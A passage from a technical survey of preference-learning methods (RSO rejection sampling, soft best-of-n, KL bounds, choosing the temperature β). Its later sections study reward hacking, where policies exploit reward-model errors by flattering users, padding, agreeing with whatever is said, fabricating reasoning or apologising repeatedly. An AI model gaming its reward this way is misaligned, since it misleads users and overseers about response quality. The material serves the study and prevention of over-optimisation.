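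In simulations with a known reward, the substitute did almost as well as a design that knew the optimal policy. Choosing pairs uniformly needed more labels to do as well. Sampling responses in proportion to the supervised model's probabilities did badly and hardly improved with more labels. The common practice of generating two responses and having someone compare them is similar, so it may waste labels when the supervised model concentrates on a few answers. In a simulation with 200 prompts, the method's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier method for selecting comparisons, and 58–61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO.

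In their tests on language models, Han and colleagues compared their selection method with weaker alternatives. In one test, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons. They selected either 175 out of 1,000 prompts, with one pair each, or one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both selections gave higher reward than the benchmark at the same KL divergence. In the other test, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 dialogue comparisons. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the selected pairs gave higher win rates than the benchmark at all three decoding temperatures.

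The baseline in each case was the first pairs or responses in the list. In their language model experiments, Han and colleagues did not compare their selection method with Dope, ActiveDPO or even the rule of pairing the best response with the worst. The dialogue comparisons were also already labelled, so that experiment only simulates a saving in annotation. The method is less useful to a developer who labels with a reward model, because each extra label then takes only one token of output.

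## Drawing from the optimal policy by rejection sampling

RSO trains on responses drawn from the estimated optimal policy, π_r(y|x) = π_sft(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Rejection sampling doesn't require computing Z(x), which is intractable for a language model. It draws responses from the supervised model, π_sft, and discards some at random, more often when the reward is low. The exact algorithm produces true samples from π_r, but Liu and colleagues use a shortened, approximate version with a fixed pool of 64 candidates per prompt.

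### Rejection sampling from first principles

Suppose someone wants samples from a target distribution p but can only draw from another distribution q, called the proposal. Let M be a number at least as large as the ratio p(y)/q(y) for every y. The procedure is:

1. Draw y from q.
2. Draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Accept y if u < p(y)/(M·q(y)). Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.

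The choice of M keeps the fraction in step 3 at or below 1, so it can serve as a probability. The chance of drawing a particular y and then accepting it is

q(y) · p(y)/(M·q(y)) = p(y)/M.

The proposal cancels, so the accepted responses are distributed according to p. Summing over all y gives an acceptance rate of 1/M. As *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) notes, the number of draws up to the first acceptance follows a geometric distribution with mean M. If the proposal is close to the target, M can be near 1 and few draws are rejected.

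Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace rejection sampling to John von Neumann in 1951. They also show that, with a fixed number n of draws, the probability of accepting none is at most e^(−n/M), and any accepted draw follows the target distribution exactly.

### The acceptance rule in RSO

In RSO the target is π_r and the proposal is π_sft. Their ratio is exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), which is largest for the response with the highest reward, r_max. The smallest valid M is therefore exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). Dividing the ratio by this M gives

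π_r(y|x) / (M·π_sft(y|x)) = exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β).

π_sft and Z(x) have cancelled. The algorithm accepts a candidate when u < exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), which requires only the candidate's reward and the highest reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the acceptance probability nor the optimal policy.

In the four-response example at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities for A to D are 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1. In 10,000 draws, the supervised model produces about 5,000 A's, 3,000 B's, 1,500 C's and 500 D's, of which the rule accepts about 249, 406, 552 and 500. The 1,707 accepted responses are 14.6% A, 23.8% B, 32.3% C and 29.3% D, which match the probabilities under the optimal policy.

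### A pass by hand

Liu and colleagues apply the rule to a stored pool of candidates. On each pass, their program draws a random number for each candidate and removes the candidates it accepts. If it has accepted too few by the end of a pass, it finds the highest reward among the remaining candidates and makes another pass.

The table shows a first pass over eight candidates at β = 0.5, with made-up random numbers, followed by the acceptance probabilities for the second pass.

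| Reward | Acceptance probability, first pass | Random number | Result | Acceptance probability, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.63 | accept | |
| 1.6 | 0.449 | 0.71 | reject | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.202 | 0.15 | accept | |
| 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.88 | reject | 0.301 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.35 | reject | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.52 | reject | 0.061 |
| −0.3 | 0.010 | 0.94 | reject | 0.022 |
| −1.0 | 0.002 | 0.27 | reject | 0.006 |

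The acceptance probabilities for the first pass sum to 1.9, which is the expected number of acceptances. Once the top response is removed, the highest remaining reward is 1.6. This multiplies every remaining probability by e^(0.4/0.5), or 2.23, and leaves their ratios unchanged. The candidate with reward 1.6 therefore goes from a 45% chance of acceptance to certain acceptance.

Because the best remaining candidate always has an acceptance probability of 1, every full pass accepts at least one response, so the program needs at most eight passes to collect eight responses. With a very large β, it accepts and returns the first eight candidates. With β close to zero, each pass accepts only the best remaining candidate, so the program returns the eight highest-scoring responses. The common practice of keeping the top k of n is therefore a special case of Liu and colleagues' algorithm.

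### The acceptance rate

Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, the algorithm yields distinct samples from π_r with an expected acceptance rate of

E[exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)],

where the expectation is over responses from the supervised model and r_max is the highest reward among responses not yet accepted. This is 1/M from the general method, written in terms of rewards.

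For the four responses at β = 1, the acceptance rate is 0.5×0.050 + 0.3×0.135 + 0.15×0.368 + 0.05×1 = 0.171. At β = 0.5, the first three acceptance probabilities fall to 0.002, 0.018 and 0.135, and the rate drops to 0.077. Eight acceptances, with repeats allowed, would take on average about 47 draws at β = 1 and 104 at β = 0.5, so a pool of 64 would usually be enough at β = 1 but not at β = 0.5.

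As β approaches zero, the acceptance rate approaches 0.05, the supervised model's probability of giving D. If the best response had a probability of one in a million, the rate could fall that low. If all rewards lie within a range R, the rate is at least exp(−R/β). Length does not affect this bound, and a long response is no harder to accept than a short one with the same reward. The rate is low when reward differences are large relative to β and the supervised model rarely produces the best responses.

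*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this as the main weakness of RSO. In its example, the average response has a reward 1 below the best and β is 0.1, so the acceptance rate is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. On average, 0.003 responses from a pool of 64 would be accepted. Liu and colleagues' program would still return eight because it lowers the standard for acceptance after each pass, but these would be little more than the eight with the highest rewards. The paper warns that training on such samples can give a worse model than ordinary DPO.

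Its remedy is to lower the temperature in stages, using samples from each stage as proposals for the next. With eleven stages, the acceptance rate in this example would be about 40% per stage. But if every stage filters the same original pool, still only one candidate in 22,000 passes all eleven, so the stages save nothing. They help only if each stage has a new source of candidates, such as a model trained on the previous stage's samples.

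### Where the fixed pool departs from the theorem

The true r_max is unknown, so Liu and colleagues use the highest reward in the pool. This causes little error when the best response is reasonably common. Sixty-four draws from the supervised model miss D only 3.8% of the time. In those cases, C's reward is used as the maximum, and the accepted responses still have the correct proportions among A, B and C. If the program kept repeated candidates and stopped at its first acceptance, it would return D almost exactly as often as the optimal policy does.

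But the algorithm cannot select a rare response that is missing from the pool, however it reweights the existing candidates. A response with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 94% of pools. Even if its reward were so high that the optimal policy almost always produced it, the algorithm would accept it first at most 6% of the time.

Taking eight distinct responses causes another error. In the hand-worked pool, drawing with probability proportional to exp(r/β) would pick the top candidate 53% of the time, for an average reward of 1.66. If we take four distinct candidates, the top one can make up only a quarter of the sample, and the average reward can't exceed 1.45 even if the other three are the next best. Sampling without replacement therefore flattens the distribution, especially when the weights are very uneven.

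The effect can be large in a pool of 64. Suppose the supervised model's rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's mean reward is 2 above the supervised mean. On average, only about 1.5 of the 64 candidates score that high, and the eight best average 1.6 above the supervised mean. Any eight distinct candidates will therefore usually average less than the optimal policy does. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited supply of candidates, so removing a few hardly changes what remains.

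Liu and colleagues' published program also merges identical responses, because it stores candidates in a dictionary keyed by their text. A pool of 64 from the four-response example contains about 32 copies of A and 3 of D, but the dictionary holds one of each, so the supervised model's frequencies are lost. In the first pass at β = 1, D accounts for 64% of the expected acceptances and A for 3%, compared with 29% and 15% under the optimal policy. The program would also fail if eight responses were requested, since it would run out after four. Exact repeats are rare among long texts, so this matters mainly for short answers.

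Liu and colleagues generate candidates from π_sft with a decoding temperature of 0.7 and top-k sampling with k = 40, so the model picks each token from its 40 most likely options. These settings change the candidate distribution from π_sft to a different distribution, q. Sampling and acceptance together therefore target q(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), after normalisation.

Treating each of the four responses as a single token gives a rough idea of the effect. A decoding temperature of 0.7 raises A's probability from 50% to 59% and lowers D's from 5% to 2.2%. After reward weighting at β = 1, D makes up 17% of the accepted responses instead of 29%. One could correct for the temperature by multiplying each candidate's weight by π_sft(y|x)/q(y|x), but this ratio can vary enormously between long responses.

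No weight can correct for top-k sampling, because it removes some responses entirely. If the tokens outside the top 40 have a total probability of 1% at each step, about 33% of 40-token summaries drawn from the full supervised model contain at least one of them, and the top-k sampler can never produce those summaries. Many of them may be poor, and avoiding unlikely tokens may well be worth the loss in accuracy.

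These errors don't change DPO's target under ideal conditions, but they would shift the target of a model fine-tuned directly on the accepted responses.

### Errors that more candidates cannot remove

A larger pool would reduce the errors from missing responses and from sampling without replacement, but the reward model's mistakes would remain. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for any method that selects responses using a base model and an imperfect reward model. The paper measures coverage by C, the average of π(y|x)/π_sft(y|x) over responses from a good comparison policy π. A large C means the base model rarely gives the responses that π often gives.

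For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, they construct a case in which the method's true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at least

¼ · √(C·ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's own responses. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25. The reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still be badly wrong about the rare ones that score highest.

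On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. RSO shares some of this risk of declining accuracy, because it almost always accepts the highest-scoring candidate in the pool. Huang and colleagues also use rejection sampling, but for a target with a χ² penalty, which is heavier than the KL penalty for very large increases in a response's probability. They prove that this method's performance does not deteriorate as the number of candidates grows.

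### Computing cost

Once the candidates have scores, the rejection step takes almost no compute. Each pass needs one exponential and one random number per candidate, with no further calls to either model. Nearly all the compute goes into generating and scoring the pool, and even that is small compared with training. Liu and colleagues point out that servers can process a prompt once and reuse the result for all 64 responses, and that the reward model can process the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

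They also argue that 64 candidates is modest compared with earlier work. The developers of Llama 2 sampled up to 100 responses per prompt, and Gao and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 in a study of reward over-optimisation.

The fixed pool makes the amount of computation predictable. Exact rejection sampling would continue until it had accepted enough responses, which could take thousands of draws for a prompt where good answers are rare. Liu and colleagues' program does the same amount of computation for every prompt, but the accuracy of its samples depends on the prompt's difficulty.

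### Soft best-of-n

A simpler procedure uses the same weights without rejecting anything. It draws n candidates from π_sft and returns candidate i with probability

λ_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) calls this soft best-of-n. As β approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with n = 1 it samples directly from the supervised model. For a fixed β, its distribution approaches the optimal policy as n grows. The highest reward, r_max, cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the method doesn't need to estimate it.

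*Q-Probe* (2024) describes this kind of sampling as an approximation to rejection sampling, with the number of candidates in place of M. It takes the same time for every prompt and runs easily in parallel, but it is only approximate with finitely many candidates. In the four-response example at β = 1, soft best-of-8 returns D about 19% of the time and soft best-of-64 about 28%, compared with 29% for the optimal policy. At β = 0.5, soft best-of-64 returns D 60% of the time, compared with 65% for the optimal policy.

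*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining error. If π_n is the distribution of the returned response, then

KL(π_r‖π_n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) over the supervised model's responses, divided by its mean. CV² also equals the χ² divergence of π_r from π_sft, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses as a measure of coverage. In the four-response example, CV² is 1.6 at β = 1 and 7.9 at β = 0.5, so the bounds for n = 64 are 0.025 and 0.12 nats.

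For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound can be replaced by sinh²(1/(2β))/n, which doesn't depend on the supervised model. With this replacement, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats takes about 28 candidates at β = 1, 139 at β = 0.5 and 550,000 at β = 0.1.

These guarantees are pessimistic. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* argues that the error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/n, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose two equally likely responses have exp(r/β) equal to 3 and 1, so the optimal policy picks the better one 75% of the time. Soft best-of-2 picks it 62.5% of the time and soft best-of-4 picks it 69.4% of the time. Doubling n therefore reduces the KL divergence from 0.035 to 0.008 nats, more than a factor of four. With a finite set of responses, the error in each probability shrinks roughly as 1/n and the KL divergence roughly as 1/n². For the four responses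 at β = 1 and n = 64, the actual divergence is about 0.0006 nats, far below the bound of 0.025.

### How far soft best-of-n moves from the supervised model

A developer may also want to know how far the sampled responses depart from the supervised model. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for every n

KL(π_n‖π_sft) ≤ KL(π_r‖π_sft).

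Soft best-of-n therefore never has a larger KL divergence from the supervised model than the optimal policy does. In the four-response example at β = 1, the limit is 0.53 nats for any number of candidates.

KL(π_r‖π_sft) is usually unknown, so Phan and colleagues also analyse an estimate that needs only the normalised weights:

D̂ = Σ_i λ_i · log(n·λ_i).

D̂ is zero when all the candidates have equal weight and approaches log n when one candidate has nearly all the weight. Its average over many pools is an upper bound on KL(π_n‖π_sft), and it exceeds KL(π_r‖π_sft) by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A computer search for bad cases suggested that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats. Neither the upper bound nor the log 2 limit requires the rewards to be bounded.

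For the eight hand-worked candidates, D̂ is 0.78 nats, out of a maximum of 2.08. The guarantee applies to the average over pools, so this single value is not a bound. In Phan and colleagues' simulations, averaging over 16 pools was enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 pools gave a value very close to the true average.

The earlier bound from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* assumes rewards between 0 and R:

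KL(π_n‖π_sft) ≤ log[n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−R/β))].

For the four responses with β = 1 and n = 64, this gives 2.74 nats, about five times the limit of 0.53. The formula uses only the range of the rewards, so it does not account for how often the supervised model produces good responses. Phan and colleagues tested this with eight possible outputs, assigning high rewards to common outputs in one case and to rare ones in another. The true divergence was much larger when the rare outputs had the high rewards, and the average of D̂ followed it closely. The earlier bound was the same in both cases.

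The sampler can be far from the optimal policy even when its divergence from the supervised model is small. With n = 1, for example, KL(π_n‖π_sft) is zero because no reward weighting has taken place. But D̂ helps show how many distinct responses a pool can supply. Dividing n by exp(D̂) gives the number of equally weighted candidates that would have the same entropy as the pool's weights. For the hand-worked pool this is 3.7, so taking four or more distinct responses from it will flatten the distribution considerably.

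Soft best-of-n has its own difficulty with preference pairs, because it returns one response per pool. Eight independent samples would require eight pools, or 512 candidates if each pool holds 64. Drawing repeatedly from one pool requires fewer candidates but produces duplicates. Two draws from the hand-worked pool pick the same candidate 36% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a pair of identical responses. RSO avoids such pairs by sampling without replacement, but its samples follow a flatter distribution.

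Measuring an average does not require picking individual responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generates 8,192 responses per prompt, keeps all of them, and uses the exponential weights to compute the average reward and the KL divergence on each pool. This avoids the extra randomness of resampling, but a response missing from the pool still has a weight of zero.

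## Setting the temperature: reward against fidelity to the base model

The acceptance rule, soft best-of-n and the optimal policy all contain β, the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the supervised model. Lowering β produces responses that score higher but are less likely under the supervised model. How low β should go depends largely on how reliable the reward model's highest scores are.

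### The trade-off on four responses

The table shows the optimal policy at several values of β in the running example, where A to D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of D | Mean reward | KL from supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.077 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
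| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.946 | 2.94 | 2.72 |
| near 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A very large β makes every weight exp(r/β) nearly 1, so the policy nearly matches the supervised model. As β approaches zero, the policy's probability of answering D approaches 1, and its KL divergence approaches its maximum of ln 20, about 3.0 nats. In a finite pool, a β near zero keeps only the top-scoring candidates.

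Each row gives the highest mean reward that any policy can reach at that KL divergence, so the rows are points on a frontier whose slope at each point is β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the mean reward by 0.78 and the KL divergence by 1.12 nats, a gain of 0.70 per nat. Lowering it again to 0.25 raises the reward by only 0.40 and the divergence by 1.06 nats, or 0.38 per nat.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove an exact formula for the optimal policy's gain in reward over the supervised model:

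gain = β · [KL(π*‖π_sft) + KL(π_sft‖π*)].

At β = 1 the two divergences are 0.53 and 0.48, and their sum is the gain of 1.01. The gain also equals the covariance, under the supervised model, between the reward and the normalised weight exp(r/β)/Z. This form is more useful in practice because a developer can estimate it from the supervised model's samples before any training. In the paper's experiments, about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, although the estimates converged more slowly at small β.

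β has the same units as the reward, so a value that works with one reward model means nothing for another with a different scale. If all the rewards double, β must double too to give the same policy. It helps to measure β against σ, the standard deviation of the rewards that the supervised model's responses receive. If those rewards follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy raises the mean by σ²/β and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Twice the gain then costs four times the divergence.

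### Where best-of-n falls on this scale

Best-of-n has no β, but a larger n has a similar effect to a smaller β. Many papers give its KL divergence from the supervised model as exactly

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 3.17 for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same response rarely turns up twice among the n. If no response has a probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 this is 8,064δ, which is negligible for most long texts but not for short answers.

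For the four responses, the next table compares best-of-n with the frontier.

| n | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Bound on KL | Highest mean reward at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 2.23 |
| 64 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 | 2.96 |

The bound for n = 64 is higher than 3.00 nats, the minimum divergence of a policy that always answers D. With normally distributed rewards, repeats don't occur and the formula is exact. Best-of-8 raises the mean reward by 1.42σ, while the optimal policy with the same divergence (β = 0.64σ) raises it by 1.55σ. For best-of-64, the gain is 2.34σ, against 2.52σ for the optimal policy (β = 0.40σ). In both cases, best-of-n achieves a little over 90% of the gain possible at that divergence.

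Most of the general proofs concern very long responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy when a model draws its tokens independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. In real text, each word depends on the ones before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extend the result to Markov models, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. They still assume that the reward is a sum of local terms, which suits a penalty on repetition better than a judgement of whether an essay's argument is coherent.

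They prove that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the length m, goes to zero as m grows, if n = exp(mδ) for a budget of δ nats per token. The total divergence may still grow, and the required n rises exponentially with m. At 0.1 nats per token, a 40-token response needs about 55 candidates and a 400-token response about 2 × 10^17. The theorem is therefore little guide to how best-of-64 behaves on a long answer.

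For a single draw from a continuous range of outputs, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that best-of-n is identical to the optimal policy if and only if the rewards have a maximum and the shortfall of a base-model response from that maximum is exponentially distributed. If the mean shortfall is s, the matching temperature is β = s/(n − 1).

When n is small, best-of-n can fall clearly below the frontier. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible responses in which the gap remains visible until n is about 50. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) closes most of the gap by making n random. Its method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and uses the result as n. For uniformly distributed rewards, the method's KL divergence from the base model exceeds that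 of the optimal policy with the same mean reward by at most 0.007 nats.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gap by estimating the frontier for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model given prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-n lay on or near the frontier at every n from 1 to 10,000. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it even after an extensive search over settings. The comparison is a little unfair to DPO, which was trained on preference data and never used the reward model that scored its responses. Best-of-n is a useful benchmark, but it takes a lot of compute to answer users this way, because reaching the high-KL end required almost 10,000 responses per prompt.

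All these results assume that the reward model's scores are correct. Huang and colleagues' earlier proof that best-of-n is suboptimal instead concerns true reward under an imperfect reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by judging the reward model by how often it picks the wrong winner between two typical responses, and the policy by its win rate. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, although too large an n still does harm.

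Sriraman and Block argue that win rates suit tasks where people supply only comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that a response may win a comparison and still be unacceptable, for example when it opens with a refusal, then gives the harmful instructions anyway, and is compared with one that gives them directly. The choice between the measures depends on whether it matters for the task how much better one response is than another.

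### When high scores are mistakes

Suppose the reward model gives D a score of 3, but D's true reward is 0, perhaps because D flatters the user without answering the question. The other scores are correct. The policies stay the same as before, but their true rewards change.

| β | Mean score from the reward model | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
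| 1 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 2.94 | 0.11 |
| near 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

Moderate selection helps because it replaces A with B and C, but strong selection replaces everything with D. As β decreases, true reward peaks near β = 1 and returns to its starting value by β = 0.5, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

A small β is dangerous because it magnifies the reward model's errors. If the model's score is the true reward r plus an error e, the weight exp(score/β) in the optimal policy is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(e/β). D's error of 3 multiplies its odds by exp(3), or about 20, at β = 1 and by exp(6), or about 403, at β = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the resulting loss of true reward, in which the error enters through the factor exp(e/β).

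A method near the frontier can still be affected by such errors, because the frontier is computed from the reward model's scores. In this example best-of-6 lies slightly below the frontier, yet its mean true reward is 1.19, higher than the optimal policy reaches at any β. It almost never returns A, and it returns D only 26% of the time. With a different error, the optimal policy could have the higher mean true reward.

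*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned during its training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this by apologising repeatedly, and the reinforcement learning run collapsed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, agreement with whatever the user says, and fabricated reasoning among the common ways a policy raises its score without improving.

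Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true reward. Random errors can also be fairly harmless. If true rewards and errors are independent and both normally distributed, a smaller β raises the mean true reward without limit. Part of the KL divergence then only raises the average error, so the scores overstate the improvement. True reward falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses than elsewhere.

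Mean true reward can change direction more than once as selection strengthens, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it changes direction at most once. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses that score between the 90th and 99th percentiles, 1 again above the 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. The mean true reward of best-of-n is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 20, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward of individual responses changes direction at most once as the score rises. This is plausible for many reward models, but a developer who finds one peak can't be certain that it is the only one.

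*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a small reward model to imitate a stronger expert model's judgements. When the small model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Updating the reward model corrected its errors temporarily, but the policy over-optimised it again after every update. When the reward model also learned from the expert's written feedback, the policy could be optimised much further against it before this happened.

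### How much data supports how much movement

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be safe to follow further. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* estimates how much further. In its theoretical model, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a policy learns about them only through M comparisons. The largest possible gain is then proportional to

√min(K, log M),

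where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, up to constants and a factor for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The first term reflects the limited movement and the second the limited information. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further movement can only chase errors.

The accompanying experiment treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. The researchers used it to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each trained model, they found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest true reward. These peaks rose in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of their variation. The same relationship held with exponential weights, and when simulated disagreement flipped a third of the labels.

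The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment tested how the peak reward grows, so it supports the rule about K only indirectly.

Taken at face value, the theory's upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons justify between 1.2 and 2.3 more nats of KL divergence from the base model. If rewards are normally distributed, a developer who was using 3 nats (β = 0.41σ) could then lower β only slightly, to between 0.31σ and 0.35σ.

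### Adjusting the selection to the errors

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the turning point directly. It needs a set of responses scored by both the reward model and a trusted source, which could be a model too expensive to use routinely. With exponential weights, as β falls, the mean true reward changes at a rate proportional to the covariance between true reward and the reward model's score among the responses that the policy currently gives. β should therefore be lowered only while this covariance is positive. In the example with the overrated D, the covariance is 0.33 at β = 2, −0.03 at β = 1 and −0.40 at β = 0.5.

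One test of HedgeTune used 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and a reward model whose scores had been deliberately reversed at the top. Even when only the top 5% were wrong, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached 50. A second test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among annotators. With some of these models, true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, and tuning recovered the peak. Others matched the true reward so poorly that it was best not to select at all.

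One β for all prompts may still be a poor compromise. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the selection to each prompt's score distribution. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and look at how the best candidates' scores approach the maximum. If top scores are rare, they use exponential weights, because weak selection would miss the few good responses. If many candidates score near the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, they use weights that grow only linearly with the score. At a temperature of 0.1, a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of a score of 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear one.

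A parameter α interpolates between the two rules, with α = 1 giving exponential weights and α = 2 giving linear weights. Hsu and colleagues set α with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the tail of a distribution. Here it averages how much closer the top few scores are to the maximum than the next-highest score is. They tested the method on school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general assistant prompts, with up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined as the number of candidates grew. Linear weights avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule usually reached a higher true reward than linear weights and kept it as candidates were added.

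However, the shape of the score distribution is only indirect evidence about the errors. A prompt may have many candidates near the maximum because the reward model scores them too highly, or because the question is easy. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, so RSO's usual pool of 64 is barely large enough. They also acknowledge that the estimate can be inaccurate for distributions with several peaks, and that their formula for α is a heuristic.

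Sriraman and Block's alternative limits the damage without estimating a tail. It penalises any probability that the selected policy gives a response above M times the supervised model's probability. They prove that its win rate does not deteriorate as n grows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyse another option, averaging several reward models. Independent errors cancel as the number of models increases, but shared errors remain, and models trained from the same starting point often have errors in common.

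### Three settings called temperature

RSO has three settings that people call temperatures. They act at different stages, and changing one does not substitute for changing another.

| Setting | What it changes | Value in Liu and colleagues' main runs | Effect of a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding temperature | Token probabilities while the supervised model writes candidates | 0.7 | Candidates become more typical and more alike |
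| β | Which finished candidates the sampler accepts | 0.5 | Accepted responses have higher scores |
| γ | How the loss converts log-ratio gaps into predicted preferences | 0.05 | A preference of the same strength requires a larger gap |

The settings interact. A low decoding temperature usually narrows the spread of scores in the pool, so selection at the same β is weaker. Notation also varies between papers. Several write λ for β, but Khalaf and colleagues' λ and the β in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* are inverse temperatures, where a larger number means stronger selection.

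Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of "how much we trust the reward model" and recommend a small value only when that model is accurate and robust. They tested β and γ separately on Reddit summaries. With γ fixed at 0.05, they tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. With β fixed at 0.5, they tried γ values of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.05 was best.

The same reward model was used to select the responses, label the pairs, choose the checkpoint and measure the win rates in both tests. If it overrated a kind of summary, a policy that produced more of them would have won more often. The tests therefore cannot detect over-optimisation, which is the main reason to avoid a small β. This also means that over-optimisation can't explain why β = 0 lost. A likelier explanation is that the eight best candidates out of 64 are too similar for comparisons between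 them to provide much information about what to avoid.

The tests cover only one task, and they vary β in steps of a factor of ten, which is so coarse that the best value could be 0.2 or 1.5. Even a precise value would not carry over to another reward model, because Liu and colleagues' scores are log-odds against a random baseline response.

### Sampling at one temperature and fitting at another

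Standard DPO sets γ equal to β because both come from the same formula. If the labels reflect the true strength of preferences, a loss with scale γ is smallest for the policy proportional to π_sft·exp(r/γ). But RSO's sampler targets the policy proportional to π_sft·exp(r/β). Liu and colleagues use β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, so an extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², or 7.4, in the distribution they sample from, and by e²⁰, or about 485 million, in the distribution the loss would fit.

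For the four responses, the first policy answers D 65% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.65 nats. The second almost always answers D and has a divergence of 3.00 nats. RSO draws its training pairs from one of these target policies while fitting the other.

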